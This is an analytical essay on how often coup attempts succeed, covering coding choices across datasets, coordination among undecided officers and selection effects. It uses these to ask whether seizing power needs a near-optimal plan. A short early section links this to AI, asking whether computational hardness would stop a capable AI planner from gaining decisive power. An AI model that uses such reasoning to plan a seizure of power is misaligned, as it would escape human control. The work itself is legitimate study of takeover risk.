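# What coup success rates and coordination show about how good a plan to seize power must be

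## What is a coup, and what does it mean to ask how good the plan must be?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an attempt by people inside a state to remove its leader illegally. The plotters, the core group that decides whether and when to act, are usually soldiers, though ministers and other civilians in government have also attempted coups. Political scientists have counted several hundred attempts since 1950, and about half of them succeeded. One might infer from so many successes that a coup probably doesn't require a brilliant plan, but whether this follows depends partly on how the scholars counted coups and partly on what besides the plan determines the outcome.

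### What counts as a coup attempt

The most used dataset comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), in which Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. "Illegal" excludes ordinary political pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice in 2008 that his prime minister step down. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours. When the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot, nobody had yet moved to take power, so the case does not count. "Other elites" includes civilians like Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, whose attempt in 1962 failed because he could not win support across the military. Powell and Thyne point out that a definition limited to soldiers would tend to omit failures like his and so make coups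 look more successful than they are.

Several other kinds of upheaval resemble coups. A revolution comes from the population. Student protests and riots in South Korea in 1960 eventually led President Syngman Rhee to resign, but nobody within his government tried to seize power. In a civil war, the challengers are an armed force outside the state, like the FMLN rebels who launched their first major offensive against El Salvador's government in 1981. In a mutiny, soldiers or police revolt against their superiors without challenging the executive. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who rose up against their officers over poor food rations but never challenged the prime minister.

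In a self-coup, the sitting leader breaks the law to keep or extend power. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. A later example is the martial law that President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared on 3 December 2024. It lasted about six hours, until lawmakers pushed through a blockade of soldiers and police and voted it down. WTOP News' *Ousted South Korean President Yoon appeals life sentence for martial law decree* (2026) reports that a court found he had orchestrated a rebellion to establish unchecked rule; Yoon maintains that the decree was lawful and has appealed. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so their success rate doesn't show how often sitting leaders succeed at them.

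Even close observers can find it hard to tell a mutiny from a coup. On 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niger fought loyalist troops at the main airport of the capital, Niamey, and near the presidential palace. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) called this a mutiny. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, writing in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), called it a coup, and Powell and Thyne tentatively entered it in their data as a coup attempt. Ben Hammou also describes a clearer case of mutiny in Niger a year earlier, when soldiers at the Termit garrison rebelled over living conditions and detained the senior officers who had flown in to negotiate. A failed rising by junior soldiers slightly lowers the coup success rate only if it is coded as a coup rather than a mutiny.

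Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 failed, because they held power for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that one week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got the government they wanted, because plotters rarely give an honest account of their aims. A coup can meet this rule without giving its plotters lasting power. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*, a list of ten successful coups in five years, includes the one that brought Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba to power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, although other officers removed him that September.

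### Adequate and near-optimal plans

An adequate plan has a real chance of success, high enough to make an attempt worth considering, though far better plans may exist. A near-optimal plan has close to the highest chance of success that any plan could have from the same position.

Suppose a general who commands the troops in the capital would have an 80% chance of success with the best plan anyone could devise. A plan that gives him a 78% chance is near-optimal, while one that gives him 45% is adequate but far from optimal. Now suppose a lieutenant has thirty men, and even the best conceivable plan gives him only a 5% chance. If he finds that plan, he will still almost certainly fail, so a near-optimal plan need not be adequate. This also means that nobody can judge how good a plan is from its chance of success without knowing what its makers had to work with.

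One of the two standards can also be far harder to meet than the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what AI systems beyond human ability might and might not do, illustrates this with chess. Provably perfect play is out of reach even for such a system, but rules of thumb and approximate calculation produce very strong play with far less computing power. A chess player only has to beat the opponent. The comparison is limited because both chess players see every piece, whereas plotters have to guess which officers will stand by the president.

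The distinction matters for AI because some writers, including Adams (2026) in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argue that the computational difficulty of problems limits what AI can do. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects this general argument. Applied to power, the argument is that the best plans are too hard to compute, so even a very capable planner would fall short of decisive power. That difficulty offers protection only if seizing power takes a near-optimal plan.

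### Plan, position, moment and luck

Four things can decide how a coup attempt ends, and a bare record of wins and losses mixes them together.

The plan is what the plotters decide about whom to arrest, which buildings to occupy, what to announce and in what order. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook from the 1960s, concentrates on the plan. In a review of later work, the historian Danny Orbach says the handbook stresses secrecy, speed, good intelligence and tactical skill.

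Position is what plotters have before they start planning: rank, command of troops, access to the leader and the trust of other officers. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in Niger in July 2023, commanded the presidential guard, the unit whose job was to protect the president. The soldiers who rose against him three years later were mostly young men from units fighting jihadist groups in the provinces. They lost, although ABC News reports that they outnumbered the guard unit that the junta deployed against them. The two cases illustrate position but don't measure its effect, because they differ in other ways too, above all in that Russian troops came to the junta's aid in 2026. Researchers treat position as a basic dividing line between coups. Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), separates coups by senior officers, by the middle ranks and by ordinary soldiers, and finds a different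 probability of success for each. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), object that the usual datasets have lumped distinct types together, and they treat coups "from above", by leading officers, as a separate type.

Plotters also choose when to act. Officers in Gabon overthrew President Ali Bongo in August 2023, less than an hour after the announcement that he had won an election the opposition called fraudulent. In Madagascar, the military seized power in October 2025 after weeks of street protests. The same officers with the same plan might have fared worse a few months earlier.

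Luck covers whatever the plotters could neither control nor foresee. The standard example is the German officers' plot of 20 July 1944, which depended on killing Hitler. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, writes that both the conspirators and their enemies regarded his death as a necessary condition, since the troops would not follow the plotters while he lived. He survived, and the coup failed. But the failure can also be blamed on poor planning. The conspirators did not capture the radio stations, and Orbach thinks that doing so might conceivably have cut Hitler off from the world for long enough, though he adds that this would have been extremely difficult. It is a matter of judgement how much of the defeat was due to bad luck and how much to the lack of a good plan for Hitler's survival, and the same uncertainty applies to many failed coups.

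### Two garrison commanders

Most officers in an army are not in the plot. When a coup begins, these undecided officers have to choose quickly, with poor information, whether to join it, resist it or wait, and their choice can settle the outcome. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* says that it is hard for people on the ground to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and very dangerous to pick the wrong side.

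Suppose two colonels each command one of the only two garrisons near the capital. The radio announces that the army has removed the president. In this simplified case the colonels can't wait, so each must declare for the plotters or for the president. If both back the same side, that side wins and both keep their commands. If they split, their troops will fight each other. Either side might win, and the losing colonel can expect prison or a firing squad.

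Each colonel's best choice is therefore to do what he expects the other to do. If the northern colonel is confident that the southern one will join the coup, he should join too, and if he expects him to stay loyal, he should stay loyal. Game theorists use the term coordination game for a situation like this, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. It has two stable outcomes, in which both colonels join or both stay loyal, and their interests alone don't determine which one occurs. Their opinion of the president may not matter either. Both might prefer him to the plotters and still desert him because each expects the other to.

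Both colonels have heard the radio announcement, and each can be fairly sure that the other has too. If it makes each of them think that the other will probably join, joining becomes the safe choice, and a false announcement may become true within hours.

Singh built his theory of coups on this idea. A review of his book at Good Authority, a political science site, contrasts it with two older views, which treat a coup either as a battle that the stronger force wins or as an election that the more popular side wins. Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. According to Orbach, most told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, and that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards the likely winner.

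Coordination does not necessarily make coups easy. The plotters only have to persuade the army rather than defeat it, but the government can try to persuade it too. On the afternoon of 20 July 1944, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced by radio that Hitler was alive, and even some supporters of the conspiracy began to desert it. The two colonels help to explain what a plan has to achieve, but not how good it must be to achieve it against a ruler who can also broadcast.

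### The inference in steps

With these terms in place, the argument from coups to planning looks like this:

1. About half of recorded coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded.
2. The outcome of a coup turns on expectations: undecided officers join the side that they think will win.
3. Most plotters are not exceptional planners.
4. So an adequate plan is enough to seize power, and a near-optimal one is not required.

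"Enough" in the last line has to mean enough for a real chance of success. An attempt with such a chance may still fail half the time, and the plotters can be killed if it does.

The first premise is Powell and Thyne's count of 227 successes in 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. Anyone who accepts their definitions can check the individual cases. Different rules for mutinies, plots or the seven days that plotters must hold power to count as successful would change the numbers somewhat.

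Premise two is a theory with evidence behind it, but it has rivals, including Luttwak's. If coups are closer to battles, and the more competent side tends to win, the quality of the plan matters more than the story of the two colonels suggests. Even then, the plotters would only need to be more competent than the defenders on the day, and that level may be far below the best anyone could do.

The third premise is an assumption. Powell and Thyne's codebook shows that they record each coup attempt's country, country code, date, source, and whether it succeeded, but not how well it was planned. There are general reasons to think that plotters fall short of the ideal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1955 that human rationality is at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the kind that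 game theory describes. But Simon was describing people in general, and officers who launch a coup may not be typical of people in general, or even of officers. Crude reasoning can also lead to a good plan. If a dozen different plans would all do nearly as well as the best one, a mediocre planner could easily find one of them, and his plan would be near-optimal.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still have a gap, because none of them mentions the plotter's position. Suppose generals and guard commanders led most of the successful coups, and captains and sergeants led most of the failed ones. The overall success rate could still be one half. An adequate plan would then be enough for a man who already commands the president's bodyguard, but the overall rate would give a captain no reason to think the same plan would work for him.

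## How often do coup attempts succeed?

Powell and Thyne count 227 successes in 457 coup attempts, a success rate of 49.7%. Even with a perfect count, the rate would depend partly on luck, because a few attempts could have gone the other way. If every attempt had the same chance of success and no attempt affected another, the standard error of the rate would be √(0.497 × 0.503 ÷ 457), or about 2.3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval would run from 45% to 54%. Neither assumption is really true, but the interval gives a useful sense of how much chance could affect the rate. Decisions about what to count can change it by considerably more.

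### The main datasets

Albrecht and colleagues compiled the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers only coups by military officers. They compare its totals with those of five other datasets, including Singh's, one by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, and one from the Center for Systemic Peace, which catalogues political violence around the world. In *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide*, written for the Pew Research Center, DeSilver (2017) reports that the Center for Systemic Peace defines a coup as a forceful seizure of executive power by a faction within the ruling elite that brings a substantial change in both leadership and policy.

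The largest list is the *Coup d'État Project* from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, which runs to early 2026 and includes conspiracies as well as attempts. Powell and Thyne also keep their list up to date. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis (Zhu 2024), gives a recent total for Powell and Thyne's list.

| Dataset | Years | What counts | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
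|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other insiders; success means seven days in power | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Same list, updated | 1950–2017 | Same | 475 | 235 | 49.5% |
| Same list, as given by Zhu | 1950–2024 | Same | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Coup Agency and Mechanisms | 1950–2017 | Military officers only; success means ten days in power | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
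| Singh | 1950–2000 | Coups from the top, middle or bottom of the military | 471 | 238 | 50.5% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | Coups, with the plotters' rank | 409 | 207 | 50.6% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | Forceful seizure by an elite faction; success requires a change of leadership and policy | 530 | 210 | 39.6% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | Wide range of actors, including rebels | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
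| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | Same, plus conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |

Four of these datasets put the rate between 48% and 51%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because coup researchers borrow from one another, and a mistake in an old source could easily survive in several newer lists. Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier datasets, one of them from the Center for Systemic Peace. The Center's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) reports that the Center checked its own list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's list, dropping 34 events and adding 37.

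The Center for Systemic Peace's list differs most from the others. For the same years, 1950 to 2017, it has 25 fewer successes than Powell and Thyne's list and 80 more failures. The Center's stricter test of success probably explains some of the missing successes, since a coup that replaces one general with another and leaves policy alone would not qualify. But even if the Center counts all 25 of those coups as failures, its list still has another 55 failed attempts that Powell and Thyne's does not.

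Powell and Thyne's dataset differs much less from Albrecht and colleagues' Coup Agency and Mechanisms. Coup Agency and Mechanisms leaves out attempts led by civilians, which should raise its success rate by Powell and Thyne's reasoning, but its rate is slightly lower. It also leaves out some mutinies and some events whose plotters could not be identified, and it requires plotters to hold power for longer to count as successful, so these small changes may be cancelling each other out.

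### Plots that never became attempts

How conspiracies in the Cline Center's data are counted changes the success rate more than any other choice in the table. The Center sorts its events into realized coups, attempted coups and conspiracies. Leaving out the 281 conspiracies gives a success rate of 54%, and counting them as failures gives 41%. That 13-point gap is nearly three times the margin of sampling error on Powell and Thyne's figure.

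The same decision affects recent statistical work. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses the Cline data to estimate a mathematical model of coups. It counts country-years, so a country where officers tried twice in one year gets a single entry. Of the 839 country-years with coup activity, 376 (45%) had a successful coup. The paper also classifies coups labeled conspiratorial in the data as weak attacks and those labeled popular as strong ones.

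| Attack strength | Failed | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (conspiratorial) | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 54.6% |
| Strong (popular) | 11 | 71 | 86.6% |
| All | 463 | 376 | 44.8% |

The zero success rate for conspiracies is almost certainly a product of the Cline Center's coding, not evidence that small plots always fail. The scheme treats conspiracy as one possible outcome of a coup event, alongside success and failure, so an event coded as a conspiracy cannot be a success, however many people took part. If a dozen officers plot in secret and win, their coup is coded as realized.

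The 198 weak country-years are very probably plots that ended before anyone moved to take power. Their number is also close to the 205 conspiracies in a version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* that ran to 2023. Baker and colleagues in one passage credit the information on strength to Powell and Thyne, but their codebook has no variable for participation. Without the 198 cases, Baker and colleagues' success rate is 376 out of 641, or 59%.

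That 59% is not directly comparable with Powell and Thyne's 50%. Baker and colleagues' data include popular upheavals, which succeeded in 71 of 82 country-years, and count several attempts in one country-year as one, which can also shift the rate. The Cline list also contains some self-coups. It classifies the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. That attempt failed, but Zhu lists 110 attempts by leaders since 1945 to overstay their terms, of which 87 succeeded. Including such cases alongside ordinary coups tends to raise a list's success rate, even if officers are no better at overthrowing presidents.

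Whether to count foiled plots depends on what the success rate is for. Powell and Thyne's rate covers people who have already begun to move against the leader. Someone who is only starting to recruit accomplices must first avoid being caught, so the 41% rate that includes conspiracies is closer to his situation. It is still a poor estimate of his chances. It omits plots that their members quietly abandoned, which makes it too high, but Powell and Thyne note that governments sometimes invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression, and counting invented plots lowers the rate.

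Powell and Thyne rejected 167 candidate events because nobody had made an overt move against the executive. If they had counted all these as failures, the success rate in their data would have been 36% instead of 50%.

The boundary between a plot and an attempt is not always clear. The Cline Center first recorded events in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later reclassified them as a conspiracy. One reclassification hardly affects the overall success rate, but consistently classifying borderline cases one way would.

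Researchers also find successes more easily than failures, because a change in who runs the country is hard to miss, while a failed coup may leave little trace outside the local press. The Cline list grew by 161 events between the version that runs to 2023 and the version of February 2026. Only 48 came from the regular reviews of possible new events, while 66 came from a second look at events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright published in 2021. The list had a net gain of 29 successes, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies, the success rate fell from 56% to 54%, and further searching may well lower it again.

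Powell and Thyne checked their own work for this kind of bias. They tested whether the events in older datasets for which they could find no evidence clustered in particular regions or periods, as they would if thin Western press coverage were the cause. They found no statistically significant pattern. This is reassuring about events that earlier scholars recorded, but the test cannot detect attempts that nobody recorded.

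### Has the success rate changed?

Published accounts disagree about how the success rate has changed over time. In 2011, Powell and Thyne wrote that it had peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, declined until the turn of the century and then jumped, with 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 succeeding. In 2017, DeSilver used the Center for Systemic Peace's data to report a decline, from well over half of attempts succeeding between 1946 and 1969 to a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010. Baker and colleagues plot the Cline data over the whole period and call the success rate comparatively stable.

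Much of this disagreement comes from reading too much into a few cases. With 12 successes in 18 attempts, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 44% to 84%, so the jump that Powell and Thyne noticed is compatible with no change. Six successes in 24 attempts looks more like a real decline, but the strength of that evidence depends on the baseline. Six or fewer successes would occur only about 1% of the time if the underlying rate were 50%, but about 8% of the time at the Center for Systemic Peace's long-run rate of about 41%. The six successes include the coup in Zimbabwe, which was still unfolding when DeSilver wrote.

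Powell and Thyne's list uses a constant definition, so its successive totals can be compared. The list grew by 18 attempts and 8 successes between the 2010 and 2017 totals, and by another 16 attempts and 10 successes between the 2017 total and Zhu's. If Powell and Thyne made few changes to earlier years, the success rate went from 67% in 2003–2010 to 44% in 2011–2017 and then to 63%. With so few attempts in each period, we would expect swings of that size even if the underlying rate stayed near one half.

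The fall in the number of attempts is much better established. Powell and Thyne found that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in both 1963 and 1966. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year since 2010. The recent figure is higher than Powell and Thyne's list would give, again because the sources count different things. There is no clear sign that those who attempt coups have become better or worse at it.

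Recent events have barely changed the long-run success rate, which is still about one half under Powell and Thyne's rules as of late 2026. The military seized power in Madagascar in October 2025, and the Cline list includes an event in Guinea-Bissau the following month. The uprising in Niger in August 2026 failed. Adding ten attempts to Zhu's total of 245 successes in 491 would give a rate of 50.9% if they all succeeded and 48.9% if they all failed.

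### Regions and countries

Success rates differ only modestly between regions. In Powell and Thyne's data to 2010, the rate was 56% in Asia, 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas and 46% in the Middle East. It was 33% in Europe, but on only 12 attempts. If every region had the same underlying rate, differences at least this large would appear more than half the time, according to a chi-squared test. The regional figures are therefore not good evidence that coups are easier in one part of the world than another.

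Individual countries differ far more. These are the eleven that head the updated Powell and Thyne list, with data to 2023:

| Country | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Argentina | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Sudan | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Haiti | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Venezuela | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Iraq | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Syria | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Thailand | 12 | 8 | 67% |
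| Ecuador | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Burundi | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Guatemala | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Chance could explain Haiti's nine successes in 13 attempts, but it is a poor explanation for Venezuela's 13 failures in a row. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, a country with 13 attempts would succeed in nine or more about 13% of the time, so one or two such records among eleven countries would be unremarkable. All 13 would fail only once in 8,192 times, which is very unlikely even for the most extreme of eleven countries. Something about Venezuelan governments, or about the people who tried to overthrow them, made success much less likely than the world average.

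Some coup attempts can therefore have very little chance even when the overall success rate is near one half. Albrecht and colleagues find that coups by senior officers succeed much more often than coups by lower ranks.

### After the seventh day

All these rates depend on how success is defined. Powell and Thyne, like many scholars before them, use a seven-day rule that follows William Thompson, who in 1973 counted a coup as successful if the new ruling arrangement lasted at least a week. In a coup that meets this rule, the plotters displaced the leader and the government did not immediately recover, but the plotters need not have wanted power for themselves. Powell and Thyne cite the 2005 coup in Mauritania, whose leaders went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from standing.

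Albrecht and colleagues chose ten days because the period just after a coup is uncertain and foreign governments' reactions can still affect the result. The three extra days compared with Powell and Thyne's test seem to make little difference. Albrecht and colleagues count 229 successes and Powell and Thyne count 235 for the same years, and other differences in their rules also contribute to that gap. Extending the test to a year would be a much bigger change. Damiba's coup in Burkina Faso, for example, would count as a failure because he lasted only eight months.

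Damiba's fate also shows how counter-coups affect the success rate. When one group of officers overthrows another that took power the same year, both coups count as successes, even though the first group has lost power. A country with many successful coups may therefore be one where officers can seize power easily but nobody holds it for long.

Zhu used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something lasts, to compare leaders who took power in coups with leaders who illegally extended their terms. The coup leaders had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal. But leaders who overstay have usually had years to fill the army and the courts with loyal people before breaking the law, so the comparison doesn't show that coup leaders are less secure than other newcomers.

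The Institute for Advanced Study's essay reports Singh's finding that a country's history of successful coups is one of three factors behind the risk of another. Soldiers who have seen a coup work are more willing to try one, which puts the leader it installed at risk.

Bolivia, an extreme example, had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, about one every eighteen months. Eleven succeeded, about one every three years. Some of the attempts targeted governments that had not come to power by coup, so these figures don't measure the rate of counter-coups. But a Bolivian officer who had just seized the presidency could reasonably expect to face a coup attempt within two years.

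## Does a success rate near one half show that mediocre plans are enough?

The success rate covers only plots that someone launched. Officers who expect to fail tend not to try, so the attempts on record had better prospects than plots in general. Because of this selection effect, the rate overstates how well an average plot would do. It also makes it hard to see much of the difference that good planning makes, which is a bigger problem for the argument that an adequate plan must be enough because half of all attempts succeed.

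### The launch threshold

Suppose that a successful coup would be worth B to the plotters, compared with leaving things as they are, and that a failed one would cost them C. If their chance of success is p, their expected payoff is

pB − (1 − p)C

An attempt is worth the risk if this is at least zero. Rearranging gives p(B + C) ≥ C, or

p ≥ C / (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the launch threshold, the lowest chance of success at which plotters find an attempt worthwhile. It is one half when the gain and the loss are equal, one third when the plotters value power twice as much as they fear punishment, and three quarters when they fear punishment three times as much as they value power. The model of Baker and colleagues applies the same fraction to a potential participant who is deciding whether to join.

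Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, starts from this formula. Nobody can measure how much a colonel values becoming president or avoiding execution, so Zhu treats B and C as roughly equal, which gives a threshold of 50%. The observed success rate of 49.9% appears to confirm this almost exactly.

This argument is weaker than it looks. We can't assume two quantities are equal just because we can't measure them. The argument also treats 50% as the minimum chance of success at which plotters act. If some of them had much better chances than that, the average success rate should be clearly above 50%. Zhu partly anticipates this, noting that the overall rate is an average and need not match what plotters believed beforehand, and that some plotters are irrational or are trying to save their own lives.

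### What better planning does to the success rate

Suppose 600 plots have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The plotters launch only those with a chance of at least 0.4, which means that they value success one and a half times as much as they fear failure. The 200 plots they launch have an average chance of 0.5, so about 100 succeed, although the average across all 600 is only 0.3.

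Now suppose that better planning adds 0.1 to every plot's chance of success. The chances then run from 0.1 to 0.7, and 300 plots are above the threshold. Their average chance is 0.55, so about 165 succeed.

Better planning has raised every plot's chance of success by ten percentage points. The 200 plots that would have gone ahead anyway now succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%. Another 100 weaker plots, which the plotters would previously have dropped, now go ahead too and succeed 45% of the time. Attempts have therefore risen by 50% and successful coups by 65%, but the overall success rate has risen only from 50% to 55%. Someone looking only at that rate might conclude that planning adds five percentage points to a plot's chances instead of ten.

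So the same success rate is compatible with very different returns to planning. Suppose one country has a formidable presidential guard, and plotters need a near-optimal plan to reach a 50% chance of success. A mediocre plan there would have a 10% chance, and nobody would act on it. In another country the guard is weak, so a careless plan has a 50% chance and a good one would have 90%. If plotters in both countries launch at 50%, the two countries will have similar success rates, even though mediocre plans are enough only in the second.

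The record does support the more modest claim that imperfect plans sometimes succeed. Coup plotters work in secret, often in a hurry, and can't ask most of their colleagues which side they would take, so it is very hard to believe that all 245 successes on Powell and Thyne's list came from plans close to the best available. But we can't tell from the success rate how much more often better plans would have succeeded.

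### Plotters who wait for their moment

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), an economics working paper, takes the selection argument further. Capozza argues that attempted coups are nothing like a random sample of plots, because plotters wait and move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. If those prospects improve gradually, the chance of success at launch will be about equal to the lowest chance the plotters would accept, however long they waited. The success rate then measures the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, not how weak or strong the governments were.

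A surgeon who operates on anyone with at least an even chance of survival would show the same pattern. If her technique improves, she can accept patients she used to turn away. If she takes each new patient as soon as the odds reach one half, her patients' survival rate stays at one half, but she operates on more people. In Capozza's account, better planning likewise would not raise the success rate even by the five points in the example above. It would let planners reach the threshold sooner and more often.

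This strict version depends on some assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that waiting has some drawback, such as the danger that an accomplice talks, because a plotter who could wait safely would hold out for better odds than the bare minimum. Prospects can also improve suddenly. If the president flies abroad and a 30% chance becomes 70% overnight, the plotters launch well above their threshold, and the success rate again depends on circumstances as well as on their willingness to take risks.

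It is also unclear how one could disprove Capozza's account. Capozza holds that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, which would be strange if the stronger side simply won. The threshold can explain this if those actors have more to lose, or less to gain, and so insist on better odds. But unless someone measures gains and losses independently, some ratio of the two will fit any success rate. Taken literally, the Center for Systemic Peace's rate of about 40% would mean that plotters value success one and a half times as much as they fear failure, while the Cline Center's 54%, which leaves out conspiracies, would mean that they fear failure slightly more. This difference comes from coding rules, so it seems a poor reason to change our view of what plotters want.

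### Why attempts could fall without changing the success rate

Coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s and 1970s, while the success rate has stayed near one half. Capozza argues that the threshold explains this. If governments become harder to overthrow, fewer plots reach the threshold, but those that reach it have about the same chances as before. If plotters launched regardless of their chances, more attempts would fail as governments became harder to overthrow.

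Baker and colleagues note that the same pattern could come from stronger regimes, weaker incentives to rebel, or changes in what people know or how easily they can coordinate. We can use the 600 plots to compare some of these explanations. In the table, "stronger regimes" means that every plot's chance of success falls by 0.1, though never below zero.

| Change | Launch threshold | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
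|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Stronger regimes | 0.4 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Smaller rewards for success | 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Half as many plots, equally good | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

All three changes halve the number of attempts, and none moves the success rate by more than five percentage points. There have been too few attempts in recent decades to reliably detect a change of that size. The explanation that best fits a constant rate is that fewer officers now want to seize power at all, which doesn't require plotters to have become more or less selective.

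Baker and colleagues' estimates can't settle the matter, because their model assumes that whether an attempt occurs depends only on the benefits of success. Any long-run fall in attempts therefore has to appear as a fall in benefits, as it does. When they simulated making every country more democratic by one standard deviation, which reduces the gains from a coup in their model, the number of country-years with coups fell by 7% while the success rate barely changed, from 43.5% to 43.9%. Capozza attributes this pattern to plotters checking their odds before launching a coup, but a model without such checks can also produce it.

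If a government becomes harder to overthrow but no less attractive to seize, Capozza's model predicts fewer attempts with the same success rate, while Baker and colleagues' model predicts the same number of attempts with a lower success rate. Comparing governments that differ in how well they can resist a coup is a better test of the two models than looking at the long-run trend.

### Different governments, similar success rates

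Zhu sorts the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset by the type of government they targeted. In a personalist regime, a single leader controls policy, the army and the succession. In a dominant-party regime, power belongs to a party organisation that can outlast any one leader. The attempt rates below follow from Zhu's totals.

| Government | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
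|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 110 | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist | 113 | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant-party | 82 | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 25 | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 122 | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Other | 39 | 12.1 | 53.8% |

Military governments faced coup attempts more than seven times as often as democracies did, but the attempts succeeded at nearly the same rate against both. If the true success rate were the same for every type of government, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time. Zhu takes the large gap in attempts and the similar success rates together as a sign that plotters act only when the odds look favourable.

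That reading is reasonable, and I would expect roughly this table if it were true. But the table would look much the same if the type of government affected how many officers want power and had little effect on their chances of seizing it. Officers under a junta have already seen soldiers rule and may be more inclined to try it themselves.

Zhu therefore estimates a statistical model with two linked equations. One predicts whether a country will have a coup attempt in a given year, and the other predicts whether an attempt will succeed. The model also estimates the correlation between the unmeasured influences on attempts and those on success. If plotters know things that scholars don't, and act when their chances look good, that correlation should be positive.

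The estimated correlation is 0.709, but it is very imprecise. Its p-value is 0.445, so an estimate at least that far from zero would occur about 45% of the time even if there were no correlation. Zhu concedes that selection may be weaker than expected. The model separates the two equations using the number of previous coups, which is assumed to affect whether an attempt occurs but not whether it succeeds. Previous coups had no clear effect on attempts, so they do little to help separate the equations.

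Most of the other factors in Zhu's equation for success have no statistically significant effect. An exception is higher national income, which is associated with failure. Zhu takes the lack of significant effects as support for the view that plotters have already taken the odds into account. It could equally mean that outcomes depend on luck, or on things no country-level dataset records, such as the quality of the plan. A few hundred attempts may also be too few to detect moderate effects.

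### Powell's study of attempts and outcomes

Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), comes closer to the test that would distinguish the two models. It examines coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make coups harder or less attractive. Some, such as generous military budgets, mainly affect motives. Others mainly affect the chance of success, such as splitting the armed forces into rival organisations or building up a counterweight force, an armed unit outside the army's chain of command. Powell used yearly data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008 and, like Zhu, modelled attempts and their outcomes jointly.

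Powell finds that several kinds of coup-proofing reduce the likelihood of an attempt. His journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and also reports that both dividing the forces and spending on them deter coups. The result for divided forces matters most here because dividing an army does little to make the presidency less desirable. So officers appear to weigh their chances and hold back when the odds are poor, as the selection argument requires.

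But the dissertation also finds that coup-proofing makes the attempts that still happen less likely to succeed. This counts against the strict version of Capozza's argument, in which plotters would wait until they had made up for any new obstacle and then succeed as often as before. The finding better fits the example of the 600 plots, where harder targets mostly reduce the number of attempts but also lower the success rate somewhat. Since plotters' choices about when to act remove only part of the difference in success rates, comparing those rates across different kinds of coups can still show something about what helps plotters win, though it will tend to understate the effect.

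I would not rely too heavily on this, because the rulers who most fear a coup have the most reason to divide their armies. Baker and colleagues, using a different measure of coup-proofing, find that it is associated with weaker regimes and suggest it may be a symptom of vulnerability. Their estimates imply that more coup-proofing would come with more successful coups, the opposite of Powell's finding.

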